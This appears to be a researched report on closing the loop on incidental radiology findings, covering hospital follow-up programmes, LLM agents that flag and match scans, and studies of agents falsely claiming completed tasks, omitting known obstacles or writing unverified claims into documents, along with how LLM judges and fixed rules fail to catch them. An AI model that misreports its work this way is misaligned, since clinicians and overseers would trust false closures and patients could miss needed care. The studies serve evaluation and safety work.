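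Radiologists tagged the first 601 findings, in 330 patients, in 2018 and early 2019. Of these findings, 42% received timely follow-up without any intervention, and 17% were overdue with no scan done or ordered. At first, call-centre nurses wrote to patients in their spare time. Since July 2022, a dedicated bilingual team has phoned patients, arranged for a doctor to order the scan, booked it and helped with problems such as transport. The team gives the clinicians who ordered the original scan a month to act first, and tracks each case until follow-up is complete.

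Parkland reports that the team now completes a promising 64% to 91% of outstanding cases. Comparing this range with the earlier 42% would be misleading, because the 42% is the share of patients who had timely follow-up without help, while the range describes cases the team worked on. Parkland also changed its counting method in 2023 and, as an award applicant, had good reason to present its results favourably.

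The programme's outcome records are more informative. Of 256 recent cases, 172 were stable findings, 11 were cancer and 8 led to surgery. Another three patients declined the scan, four were outside the county or network, and one had died. Recording those reasons separately lets the hospital close a case without implying that the patient had a scan.

Published accounts of such programmes are probably too favourable overall. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines*, a review of efforts to improve lung nodule follow-up, found that every included study reported better results with the new programme. Hospitals have little reason to publish projects that failed. At least one of the studies compared patients before and after a change, so some of the improvement it reported may have happened without the programme.

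### AI that reads radiology reports

Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 11 hospitals, put an early system of this kind into use in December 2020. It was not an AI agent in the sense used here, but language-processing software that searched radiology reports for lung and adrenal findings. Northwestern Medicine's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Solve One of Health Care’s Most Enduring Problems* (2022) and a news report by Radiology Business describe how it worked:

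1. Within three minutes of a radiologist signing a report, the software looked for a recommendation and alerted the doctor who had ordered the scan.
2. The doctor could order the suggested follow-up through a link or give a reason for not doing so.
3. A week later, the patient received a message or letter about the finding.
4. If nobody scheduled the follow-up, the software sent another alert.

The software flagged about 5% of studies, and roughly 90% of its lung flags were correct. Radiology Business reports more than 570,000 studies over 13 months, which implies about 28,500 flags. Northwestern Medicine reports 460,000 studies and 23,000 flags over about a year.

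Doctors interacted with the alerts nearly 5,000 times, and the hospital tracked just over 2,400 follow-ups to completion, fewer than one for every ten flags. The true completion rate was probably higher, because some scans were not yet due and others may have been done but not tracked. Still, doctors responded to fewer than one in five flags, even if every response concerned a different patient. By March 2023, the software had read 1.2 million reports and had "identified and tracked" more than 62,000 findings, according to Northwestern Medicine's *Deep-Learning Natural Language Processing Tool Identifies Imaging Findings*. That total does not separate patients who had their follow-up from those still waiting.

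### Parkland's AI agent

Parkland's developers built the agent that looks for untagged recommendations by writing instructions for Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, instead of retraining it. According to AuntMinnie, the agent correctly flagged 513 reports that called for follow-up in a sample of 10,000, compared with 83 under the tagging system. If most of those 513 patients really needed another scan, the tags missed the large majority of them.

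The developers then ran the agent silently for three months, so that it processed reports as they arrived but did not affect anyone's care. The tags picked out 1,145 of more than 120,000 studies, while the agent flagged 9,600, or about 800 per 10,000. In the earlier sample, the agent was 98.7% accurate, so it made about 130 errors in 10,000 reports and could have flagged at most about 643. Either the reports in the silent run contained more recommendations, or the agent raised more false alarms than the first test suggested.

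The agent also has to work out when the scan is due. HIMSS's *Creating a Large Language Model to Catalog Important Radiologist Recommendations*, a conference abstract about an earlier version, reports 85% accuracy for timing. The 2026 study reports 94% for extracting details such as the timing, procedure and reason. If the agent correctly flagged the nodule patient but recorded the scan as due in three years instead of three months, the patient would be on the list but nobody would call at three months.

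Nobody has shown that the agent's flags led to more completed scans. Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* says the agent led to more scheduled scans, but the agent was run silently and could not have had that effect. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers called for more research on whether the flags lead to completed imaging or better diagnoses.

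Parkland would also need many more staff to act on the flags. If 17% of the flagged patients became overdue with no scan ordered, as in 2018 and 2019, that would be about 1,600 patients every three months, or 6,500 a year. The hospital's programme recorded 827 successful interventions in 2022. The real workload might be smaller, since some flags are false alarms and many findings are minor. But a hospital that only improves detection could end up with a longer list of neglected patients.

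### Lung nodules and other incidental findings

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Safety Net for Incidentally Identified Lung Nodules* (2025) goes further by recording some of the care that followed. It covers a month in early 2024 at one large American hospital. Commercial software searched 76,507 radiology reports, and a nodule specialist reviewed every flagged report two weeks later. The search and review found 389 nodules that needed attention.

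For 272 of these (70%), clinicians had already ordered appropriate care. For the other 117, the record contained no acknowledgement of the nodule. More than half of these nodules measured over 8 mm, and 24 measured over 15 mm, so many were large enough to matter. Alerting clinicians to them led to 43 more appointments and 3 procedures.

This is better evidence than a count of flags, because some patients received care they might otherwise have missed. But the researchers counted a nodule as appropriately followed once someone ordered care, whether or not the patient received it. Two weeks is also a short wait, so some of the 117 patients' doctors might have acted later without help. The specialist's review was part of the system, so the results don't show what the software would have achieved alone.

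Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, tested whether language models can pick out individual findings within a report. They used 400 reports in which medical residents had labelled incidental lesions in six organs. They scored each model with F1, which penalises both missed findings and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The best single model scored 0.79, and a majority vote among the top systems scored 0.90. Agreement between two human readers was 0.76.

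Those scores would probably be lower in routine use. The researchers chose reports that were likely to contain an incidental lesion, and 73% of those labelled by two readers contained one. When lesions are rarer, the same model produces more false alarms for each real finding.

How radiologists word a recommendation may also affect whether anyone follows it. *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT* reports that 18 of 34 patients had breast imaging when the radiologist plainly recommended it, compared with none of 16 when the report called it optional. The numbers are small, and radiologists probably used firmer wording for more worrying findings, but clearer wording takes little effort. AuntMinnie's *Use ChatGPT-4 to extract additional imaging recs in radiology reports* cites earlier evidence that actionable wording is associated with more timely completion, and adds that only a minority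 of recommendations use such wording.

### Matching a recommendation to the completed scan

A verification agent has to decide whether a later scan is the one the radiologist recommended. This is difficult because a patient may have many scans for unrelated reasons. Park, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on this task in *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports*.

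They collected 586 CT and MRI reports that recommended follow-up of a newly found lesion, and 5,807 later reports on the same patients, about ten each. Two medical students looked for the first later scan that covered the same part of the body and either mentioned the original finding or ruled it out. A radiologist helped with difficult cases. The students found a matching scan for 417 patients and none for the other 169.

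The systems then had to find the same scans. The researchers used 60 patients to develop the instructions and tested the systems on the remaining 526. Precision is the share of a system's matches that were correct, and recall is the share of real follow-up scans that it found. Both figures can be used to roughly estimate the false-closure rate, which is the share of open loops that an agent relying on the system would mark as closed.

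| System | Precision | Recall | Estimated false-closure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trained for the task | 90.7% | 62.3% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, given the recommendation only | 84.1% | 82.5% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, given the recommendation only | 82.4% | 83.3% | 44% |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical method | 79.2% | 75.9% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, given the full original report | 74.0% | 80.7% | 70% |

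The estimate for GPT-4o with the recommendation only assumes that the 526 patients had the same mix as the whole collection, so about 374 had a follow-up scan and 152 did not. The model found about 309 of the 374. Its precision of 84.1% implies that it also made about 58 wrong matches. Park and colleagues defined a wrong match as one for a patient with no follow-up scan, so the model would have falsely closed about 58 of the 152 open loops, or 38%. Uncertainty in the precision alone puts this rate anywhere between about 28% and 50%.

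A model can make few mistakes on individual scans and still falsely close many cases. If it wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated scans as follow-up, and each patient has ten unrelated scans, about 40% of patients will have at least one false match (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Patients who have many scans, often because they are seriously ill, would face the highest risk.

In one wrong match, a radiologist had seen possible pneumonia and unclear spots in the spleen on a chest CT, and had recommended a CT of the abdomen and pelvis for the spleen. The patient later had a chest X-ray, which also showed signs of pneumonia. GPT-4o accepted the X-ray as the follow-up when it was given the full CT report, because both reports discussed the lungs. It rejected the X-ray when it was given only the recommendation, the sentence before it and basic details of the scan. Narrowing the input this way cut the estimated false-closure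 rate from 70% to 38%.

The F1 score, which the researchers used to rank the systems, is a poor guide for choosing a verification agent. GPT-4o with the narrower input ranked first on F1 and the trained Llama model second to last, but the Llama model had by far the lowest estimated false-closure rate. It missed 38% of completed scans, which would leave those patients on the list for staff to check. That would create a good deal of extra work, but it is much safer than a false closure.

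The researchers also improved GPT-OSS-20B's score by relaxing its standard. The model at first rejected scans that covered only some of the findings in a recommendation. Its F1 score rose from 0.80 to 0.83 when the researchers told it to accept those scans, because the students had accepted them too. But if a report recommended follow-up for both a lung nodule and a liver lesion, an agent using that rule could close the case after only a chest CT.

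False closures could be more common in routine use than in these estimates. In the test, every later report was already available. If a model picked an unrelated scan when the real follow-up came later, the researchers counted the error as a missed match rather than a false one. An agent working in real time would have closed the case at the unrelated scan. The students' definition also did not require the scan to happen at the right time. If the nodule patient had another chest CT for pneumonia a week later and the report mentioned an unchanged nodule, that scan could count as the follow-up, even though a week is too short to judge growth.

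The researchers had removed reports with very vague recommendations. A system can't reliably match a scan to a recommendation that doesn't specify one, and vague recommendations are common in practice. A speaker quoted in RSNA Daily Bulletin's *Using AI To Secure Imaging Follow-Up* (2022) said that 66% of follow-up recommendations omitted details such as the type of scan or the time frame.

The study tested the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so these error rates do not describe the best models of late 2026, which are much more capable. Newer models may make far fewer wrong matches, but a hospital would have to measure that on its own records. That is difficult because people disagree about which scan counts. The two students agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.846, only slightly better than GPT-4o's agreement with their final labels.

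### Agents that call patients and book visits

Phone calls helped in the mFOCUS trial, but they take staff time. Staff reached 53% to 60% of patients in the two groups due to receive calls. An AI agent that could phone everyone, in several languages and outside office hours, might therefore help. Companies already sell agents for parts of this work, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

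*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, July 2026), a map of the evidence, lists 29 agents. Zocdoc, an appointment-booking company, has a voice agent that schedules visits and stores patients' preferences. Healow Genie, from the record-system company eClinicalWorks, handles calls and after-hours questions. Salesforce, a business software company, offers follow-up calls through its Agentforce product.

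Xu and colleagues graded the evidence for the 29 agents from E0 (no peer-reviewed evaluation) to E3 (a trial or similar study showing an effect that matters to patients). Twenty agents were at E0, and the other nine were at E1, which covers early tests and simulations. None reached E2, which requires a study of the agent's effect on real clinical work. The Zocdoc and Healow agents were at E0, and Agentforce was at E1 based on the company's own observations.

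The map also covers several products from companies that make electronic records. The descriptions below rest on company announcements or press reports.

| Company | What the product is said to do | Evidence grade |
|---|---|---|
| Epic | Connects laboratory results and device readings to clinicians' workflow | E0 |
| Oracle Health | Writes notes, retrieves data from the record and suggests next steps | E1 |
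| eClinicalWorks | Reads incoming faxes and matches laboratory results to patients' charts | E0 |
| InterSystems | Drafts notes and fills in billing codes | E0 |

Some of these functions could prevent failures described earlier. In the Kansas case, software that matched faxed reports to open requests might have alerted the primary care clinician to the PET scan report. But a wrong match could attach another scan's report to a request and make the request look complete. None of the four descriptions includes checking whether a patient has had the recommended follow-up, although they are short and may leave out some of what the products do.

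Smaller companies make broader claims about follow-up. Inflo Health sells follow-up software to radiology departments, and its chief executive, Adams (2025), writes that agents now "actually perform the tasks" instead of listing them for staff. This is a company's description of its own market, not a measured result. If it is accurate, agents will also take over work in which staff might notice that a patient had misunderstood the call or couldn't travel to the appointment.

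A fair test of a calling agent would compare the number of scans or procedures completed after its calls with the number completed after calls from humans, or after letters alone. Counting calls or bookings would overstate the agent's success, as the Brigham's colonoscopy figures show. Those figures started from real appointments, but an AI agent may also report a booking it never made.

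## How often do AI agents report work as done when it is not?

In a large set of customer-service tests, AI agents wrongly reported success in about 6% of all runs, which was more than a third of the failed runs. A false completion is an AI agent's report that it did something it did not do. If an agent says it has booked the nodule patient's second CT when it hasn't, and staff close the case because of that report, the false completion becomes a false confirmation. The most detailed figures come from outside medicine, and most of them describe models that developers have since replaced.

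### Comparing claims with the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public test in which AI agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent talks to a customer, played by a language model, and uses software tools to change a booking, issue a refund or fix a phone. At the end, a program checks whether the system is in the state the task called for. Of these runs, 8,146 passed the check and 1,730 failed.

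Advani then sorted the failed runs by the agent's closing message. A program searched each message for phrases that indicate completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and for phrases that indicate failure or a handover to a person, such as "I cannot". A run counted as a "false success" if the message contained only the first kind of phrase, and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither. A person who read 200 of the runs agreed with the program's labels on 91.5% of them.

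| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

The 45% and 47% are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. Someone reading an agent's reports doesn't know which runs failed, so they need to know how many reports of success are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one in nine such claims was false in the airline and retail settings.

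Some of these claims may have been literally true. A run fails if anything in the final state is wrong, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking and accurately reported cancelling a booking could count as a false success. The rate of strictly false completions may therefore be lower, although the ambiguous runs, which make up 21% of all failures, could include more of them. For the nodule patient, a chest X-ray booked by mistake would be little better than no booking, but a check only for a new booking would miss the mistake.

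The rate also varied widely between models. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30% to 35% for two Claude models, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani found that, in its false successes, the Qwen model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. This evidence comes from one model, but it shows that longer reasoning does not guarantee an accurate report.

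### Why the telecom rate was so low

In the airline and retail settings, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom setting, the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. If the agent says the phone is working and it isn't, the customer can say so. This might explain why only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes.

Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because only one setting had a second party and that setting also differed in other ways, such as the task (fixing a phone rather than refunding a ticket). In 79% of telecom failures, the agent admitted that it could not finish or handed the customer over, compared with 38% in the airline setting and 28% in retail. Something about the tasks or the company's rules may have made a handover the natural way to end. The labelling method is a less likely explanation, because even if all the ambiguous telecom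 runs were false successes, the false-success rate would be 21%, less than half the rate in either of the other settings.

The figures also cover only the closing message. Telecom agents may have made just as many false claims earlier in the conversation and withdrawn them when the customer objected. If so, the customer corrected false reports but did not make the agents more careful. Running the same tasks with and without the customer's access would help to test this.

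The patient with the nodule could do only part of the telecom customer's job. Patients can't see the radiology department's schedule, but those who know to expect an appointment may notice that none has arrived. In Spokane, patients gave the first warning of the lost orders when they asked about scans that had not been scheduled.

### Older agents that graded themselves

Advani also studied AppWorld, a test in which agents do everyday tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%), the agent wrote "success".

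That figure is mainly of historical interest, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. It also leaves out 1,042 runs in which agents of the same two designs stopped without writing either word. If those count as failures without a false claim, the rate falls to about 49%.

The differences between apps may be more relevant today. The rate was 94.5% for Spotify and 91.9% for a note-taking app, where most of the work is reading, but 65.2% for Amazon, where the agent had to place orders or make payments. Advani suggests that failure is more obvious when a task requires a concrete change. Verification is almost all reading, so if an agent wrongly reports that it found the nodule patient's second CT, no missing order or payment would reveal the mistake.

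### LLM judges and simple classifiers

One safeguard is an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another AI system's work. Advani gave about 300 of the customer-service runs to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The best score was 0.64, and many were close to 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 when given the correct task specification, which the agent had not seen.

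Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident wording as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the closing message was confident than when the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome.

Confident wording can't be the whole problem, though. In one version of the test, Advani removed everything the agent had said and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results. The best score was then 0.605, so the judges still could not reliably tell whether the agent had made the right changes. On AppWorld, which had no closing messages to mislead them, the best score was 0.54. Advani found that judges there tended to treat long sequences of actions as a sign of success.

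Advani trained much simpler classifiers, which weigh the words and word pairs in a run, and they did better, scoring about 0.83 to 0.85 on customer-service tasks that were not in their training data. When one classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes. Out of 1,000 runs that either succeeded or falsely appeared to, staff would check 100, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20.

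The best judge caught 13% of false successes at the same flag rate, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of its test set and only 7% of the classifier's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of false successes by flagging a tenth of runs. Adjusting for this raises the judge's figure only to about 16%, so the classifier still performs much better.

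A hospital could not use such a classifier without adapting it first. When Advani trained one on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the score fell to 0.70 or lower. Adding 50 to 100 labelled false successes from the new setting, and an equal number of failures that the agent had admitted, brought the best version's score back up to between 0.79 and 0.83. To get those examples, hospital staff would have to check many agent reports against the records. The classifier also learns only what false reports tend to look like, so it can't establish whether the nodule patient had a CT. A search of the radiology system could, and Advani recommends direct checks of this kind where the stakes are high.

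### Correct outcomes reached by improper steps

A run can also end in the correct state after the agent has broken rules or misinformed the customer. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) looked for such cases in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They checked whether each agent followed the company's rules, described those rules correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one check, depending on the model and setting.

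| Model | Setting | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% |

The check on whether agents did what they said comes closest to measuring false completion. Across all runs, successful or not, GPT-5 and Kimi failed it in 1% to 7% of cases, and Mistral failed it in 7% of retail runs and 21% of airline runs. GPT-5 repeatedly promised to carry out a request the customer had confirmed, then made no tool call. A hospital agent with the same fault might tell the nodule patient that it was booking the CT and then not book it.

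These results depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the agents under test. Cao and colleagues read all 131 successful airline runs that the judge had faulted and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of them. This check shows how often the judge raises a false alarm, not how many violations it misses. Advani's study measured something different, so the two results need not conflict. The GPT-5 judge also had specific questions to answer, the company's rules and the correct outcome of each task. A hospital has no such answer key for the nodule patient, because it is still trying to find out whether the follow-up took place.

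An agent can also close a case correctly by luck. Suppose a verification agent sees a later chest CT in the patient's list of scans and closes the case without opening the report. If that CT was the recommended scan, an audit of outcomes would count the closure as correct. The same shortcut would lead the agent to wrongly close the case of a patient whose later CT was done too soon to show whether a nodule had grown.

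### Obstacles that newer models leave out

More capable models do not necessarily give more complete reports. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares two models released in November 2026 with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Its summary, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

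A report can mislead by omission even if everything it says is true. If an agent could not open another hospital's records and reported only that it had reviewed the nodule patient's case, staff would probably assume that it had seen everything. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions.

Models have also put false statements into working documents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a model that, in a simulation of the company's internal use, edited a research draft to present an equation as computed and verified when it was not. The hospital equivalent would be an agent writing "follow-up CT reviewed" in a chart without having seen the scan. Anyone who later relied on the chart, including another agent, would wrongly believe the scan had been reviewed.

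Mismatches between what agents say and what they do also occur in ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 12 routine tasks involving email, calendars, databases and similar tools. The study, by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, mainly examined how agents handle sensitive data, but reviewers who read the runs also found agents whose claims did not match their actions. No agent was both correct and safe in every task.

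### When a medical agent's tools fail

Medical agents face the same difficulty when their software tools return errors or the wrong data. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran agents in a simulated health record and deliberately introduced faults, including temporary errors, out-of-date results, data from another patient and time-outs that left it unclear whether an order had gone through. On tasks the agents could complete without faults, they failed in 32% to 68% of the runs with an assigned fault, depending on the model.

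The models were small, freely available and much weaker than the best current systems. The researchers scored the agents' answers and the final state of the record, but did not count how often an agent claimed to have finished. The failure rates therefore show only how often tool faults created an opportunity for an agent to falsely report completion.

Time-outs are the hardest of these faults to report honestly. In 60 of the tests, the order had reached the record before the error message appeared, and in another 60 it had not. The message was the same in both cases, so an agent could find out what had happened only by checking the record. Assuming success would leave some patients without an order, and always trying again would create duplicate orders for others. One model, when set to retry automatically, created duplicates in 51 of the 60 tests in which the first order had gone through.

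Giving agents a written checklist for verifying patients, data and orders had mixed results. It raised one model's success rate under faults from 49% to 60% but did not help two others. Zhan and colleagues had more success with MedGuard, software that makes such checks automatically and compares the record before and after an order. MedGuard raised the same model's success rate to 79%. But when a new order took a moment to appear in the record, all four models tested with MedGuard failed every time. An order waiting in a queue between two hospital systems could cause the same problem.

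An agent can also give a false report because a tool returned incomplete data without an error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 tools that agents use for biomedical research. Most of the failures that reviewers confirmed arose in the tools or the software connecting them, before the agent interpreted anything. The sample was not representative, but the same problem could happen in a search of hospital records. If the search returns only the first page of the nodule patient's scans, an agent may describe what it received accurately and still be wrong about the patient.

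An agent may also skip its tools. *MedCTA* (2026), a test of agents that use clinical tools, includes a case in which GPT-5.4 was supposed to compare developmental findings. It used no tools and wrote a fluent answer that reversed the direction of the difference. The same mistake in comparing two chest CTs could lead an agent to report that a growing nodule is shrinking.

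## Can a second AI, a fixed rule or a clinician catch a false report?

Each of these checks catches some false reports and misses others. In the most detailed test on medical agents, fixed rules caught every order that an agent falsely claimed to have submitted, and a panel of LLM judges caught nine in ten. The panel missed about two-thirds of the cases in which an agent misreported a value from the record. In a comparable role, doctors reviewing AI-written replies to patients also missed about two-thirds of the faulty ones.

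### Planting errors in correct runs

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs by medical agents, planted one error in each copy, and asked LLM judges to assess the results. The runs came from MedAgentBench, a public test in which an agent uses a simulated health record with data on 100 patients to look up results, record measurements, and order drugs, tests and referrals. Physicians wrote the 300 original tasks. Ghafouri added 15 on replacing magnesium and potassium because only three of the originals called for a drug order.

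Two freely available models attempted every task twice, for a total of 1,260 runs. Fewer than half passed the benchmark's own grader, which checks the outcome against reference answers and rules for each order. Ghafouri kept only runs that also passed stricter fixed rules. These required, for example, that the agent have the right patient, look up the necessary laboratory result before ordering, and submit every order it claimed to have placed. Where the agents had produced no suitable run, Ghafouri scripted one from the reference solution. The final set had 193 correct runs, 56 of them scripted.

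Ghafouri used these to make 416 faulty runs with eight kinds of error. Ghafouri created false completions, for instance, by deleting the agent's order request but keeping its closing statement that it had placed the order. Misreported values came from changing a number in the agent's answer or reasoning so that it contradicted the record.

Six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. Ghafouri varied the wording of the instructions and how much of each run the models could see, and collected 32,112 verdicts.

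### Paired discrimination

A judge can catch nearly every error by flagging nearly everything. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, describes an extreme case from a simulated customer-service desk, in which a small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also all 100 of the correct ones.

Ghafouri therefore used a measure from Mohammadi's study called paired discrimination. It compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

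Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the correct run. Pairs in which it flagged both runs or neither add nothing to the score.

Suppose a judge assesses ten pairs. It flags both runs in four pairs, only the faulty run in three, only the correct run in one, and neither in two. It has caught seven of the ten faulty runs but also flagged five of the ten correct ones. Its paired discrimination is (3 − 1) / 10, or 0.2. A perfect judge would score 1, and one that flagged runs at random would score about 0.

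Paired discrimination matters most when the text the judge reads doesn't show the error. In one of Mohammadi's tests, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, and its reply to the customer was the same as in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of such faults, depending on the type. The judge read identical text in both cases, so it could not tell the faulty runs from the correct ones. It flagged the correct runs just as often, which made its paired discrimination zero.

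### What the judges needed to see

Ghafouri's judges were equally unable to identify faulty runs when they saw only the task and the agent's final answer. When asked for an overall assessment, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not distinguish them from the faulty ones. The table gives the average results when Ghafouri told them to check each step instead.

| What the judges saw | Δ, error left the answer unchanged | Δ, error changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
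|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Showing the judges the record's responses raised their overall discrimination by 0.39 and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. Without those responses, a judge can see that an agent ordered potassium but can't see the potassium level that would justify the order. When judges saw the full run, including the agent's reasoning, overall discrimination was 0.75.

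Showing the judge the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning sometimes repeated the wrong value. Rewording the instructions changed the results by at most 0.10.

If an agent reports finding a second CT for the nodule patient, a judge that reads only this report has nothing to check it against. It would also need the radiology system's response to the agent's search.

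### What the rules and the judges caught

The fixed rules and the judges had different weaknesses. The six judges were given the full run and checked each step, and the table compares their majority vote with the rules.

| Planted error | Runs | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order claimed but never submitted | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 70% | 35% |
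| Necessary laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

A rule can easily catch a false completion by comparing the orders an agent claims to have placed with the requests it sent. The judges missed six of the 60 false completions, even though the missing request was the only thing wrong. They still did much better than the judges in Advani's customer-service study, which did little better than guessing. The failures in that study arose naturally, and many were probably subtler than a deleted order.

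The rules missed every wrong code because none of them covered codes, but the judges caught them all. Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97% of the errors. The dozen or so that both missed must all have been misreported values, because for every other kind of error, one of the two methods caught every case.

Accepting misreported values would be a serious weakness in a system that follows up test results. If the nodule had grown from 6 mm to 9 mm and an agent reported it as unchanged, most of these judges might well have accepted the report. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed runs with misreported values, and nine acknowledged that the value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

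A majority vote caught only 35% of the misreported values, compared with 49% for the average judge, because the judges that missed an error outvoted those that caught it. Voting helped with false completions, catching 90% compared with the average judge's 80%. Across all errors, combining the six judges raised discrimination only slightly, from 0.81 for the best single judge to about 0.85, because the judges tended to miss the same errors.

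Medical training did not help either. MedGemma 27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B adapted for medicine, scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. When given the full run, it missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine.

The rules' scores somewhat overstate how well they work. Ghafouri designed them with errors like these in mind, and a correct run could enter the study only if it passed them, so the main test could not measure how often they raise false alarms. The unmodified runs provide a little evidence on this. The rules flagged nine of the 587 runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result on which that decision depended.

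Other rules may raise many more false alarms. Mohammadi wrote one that required an agent to take its steps in a set order. On the scripted runs, it caught all 50 faults of one type and raised no false alarms. But it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed every other rule, presumably because the agent had done acceptable work in a different order.

### Why three out of four warnings could be false

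Three-quarters of the runs in Mohammadi's test and about two-thirds of those in Ghafouri's main comparison contained a fault. Faulty runs should be much rarer in a hospital, so a larger share of warnings would be false. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct.

Gemma 3 27B caught 85% of the planted errors and flagged about 2.6% of the correct runs. At those rates, if an agent completed 10,000 runs and 100 were faulty, the model would catch about 85 of the faulty runs and wrongly flag about 260 of the correct ones.

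| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 85 |
| Correct | 9,900 | about 257 |
| All | 10,000 | about 342 |

Of the 342 warnings, 85 are real, or about one in four. There are 99 correct runs for every faulty one, so even the judge's low false-alarm rate produces more false warnings than real ones. If 5% of runs were faulty instead of 1%, 63% of the warnings would be real. The share of faulty runs in hospitals is unknown, but in Advani's customer-service tests, about 6% of all runs ended in a false report of success.

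One real error in every four warnings may be acceptable, because staff would check 342 runs instead of 10,000 and still find 85 of the 100 errors. But they could learn to expect false alarms and stop checking carefully, as many clinicians have with alerts in the health record.

The choice of judge also matters more than the overall scores suggest. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B caught 96% of the errors but flagged 14% of the correct runs, so if 1% of runs were faulty, only about one warning in 15 would be real. The smaller gpt-oss 20B caught 71% of the errors and flagged about 1% of the correct runs, so roughly four warnings in ten would be real. But that estimate rests on only one or two flagged runs out of 193 and could change a good deal with a slightly different sample. The false-alarm rate of Mohammadi's best judge is also uncertain. The judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but its true rate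 could still have been as high as 3.6%. At that rate, nearly half its warnings would be false if 5% of runs were faulty.

### Orders that the server never saved

Ghafouri's simulated record acknowledged every order but did not save it. The study could therefore test whether an agent had sent a request, but not whether the order stayed in the record or reached the department that had to carry it out.

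This limits what the perfect score on false completions means. In Spokane, clinicians did submit the orders that ended up in the unknown queue, so a rule that compared each claim with the request behind it would have passed all of them. Catching those orders would have required checking the receiving department's system. Even that check can fail if it runs too early, as Zhan and colleagues found when orders took a moment to appear in the record.

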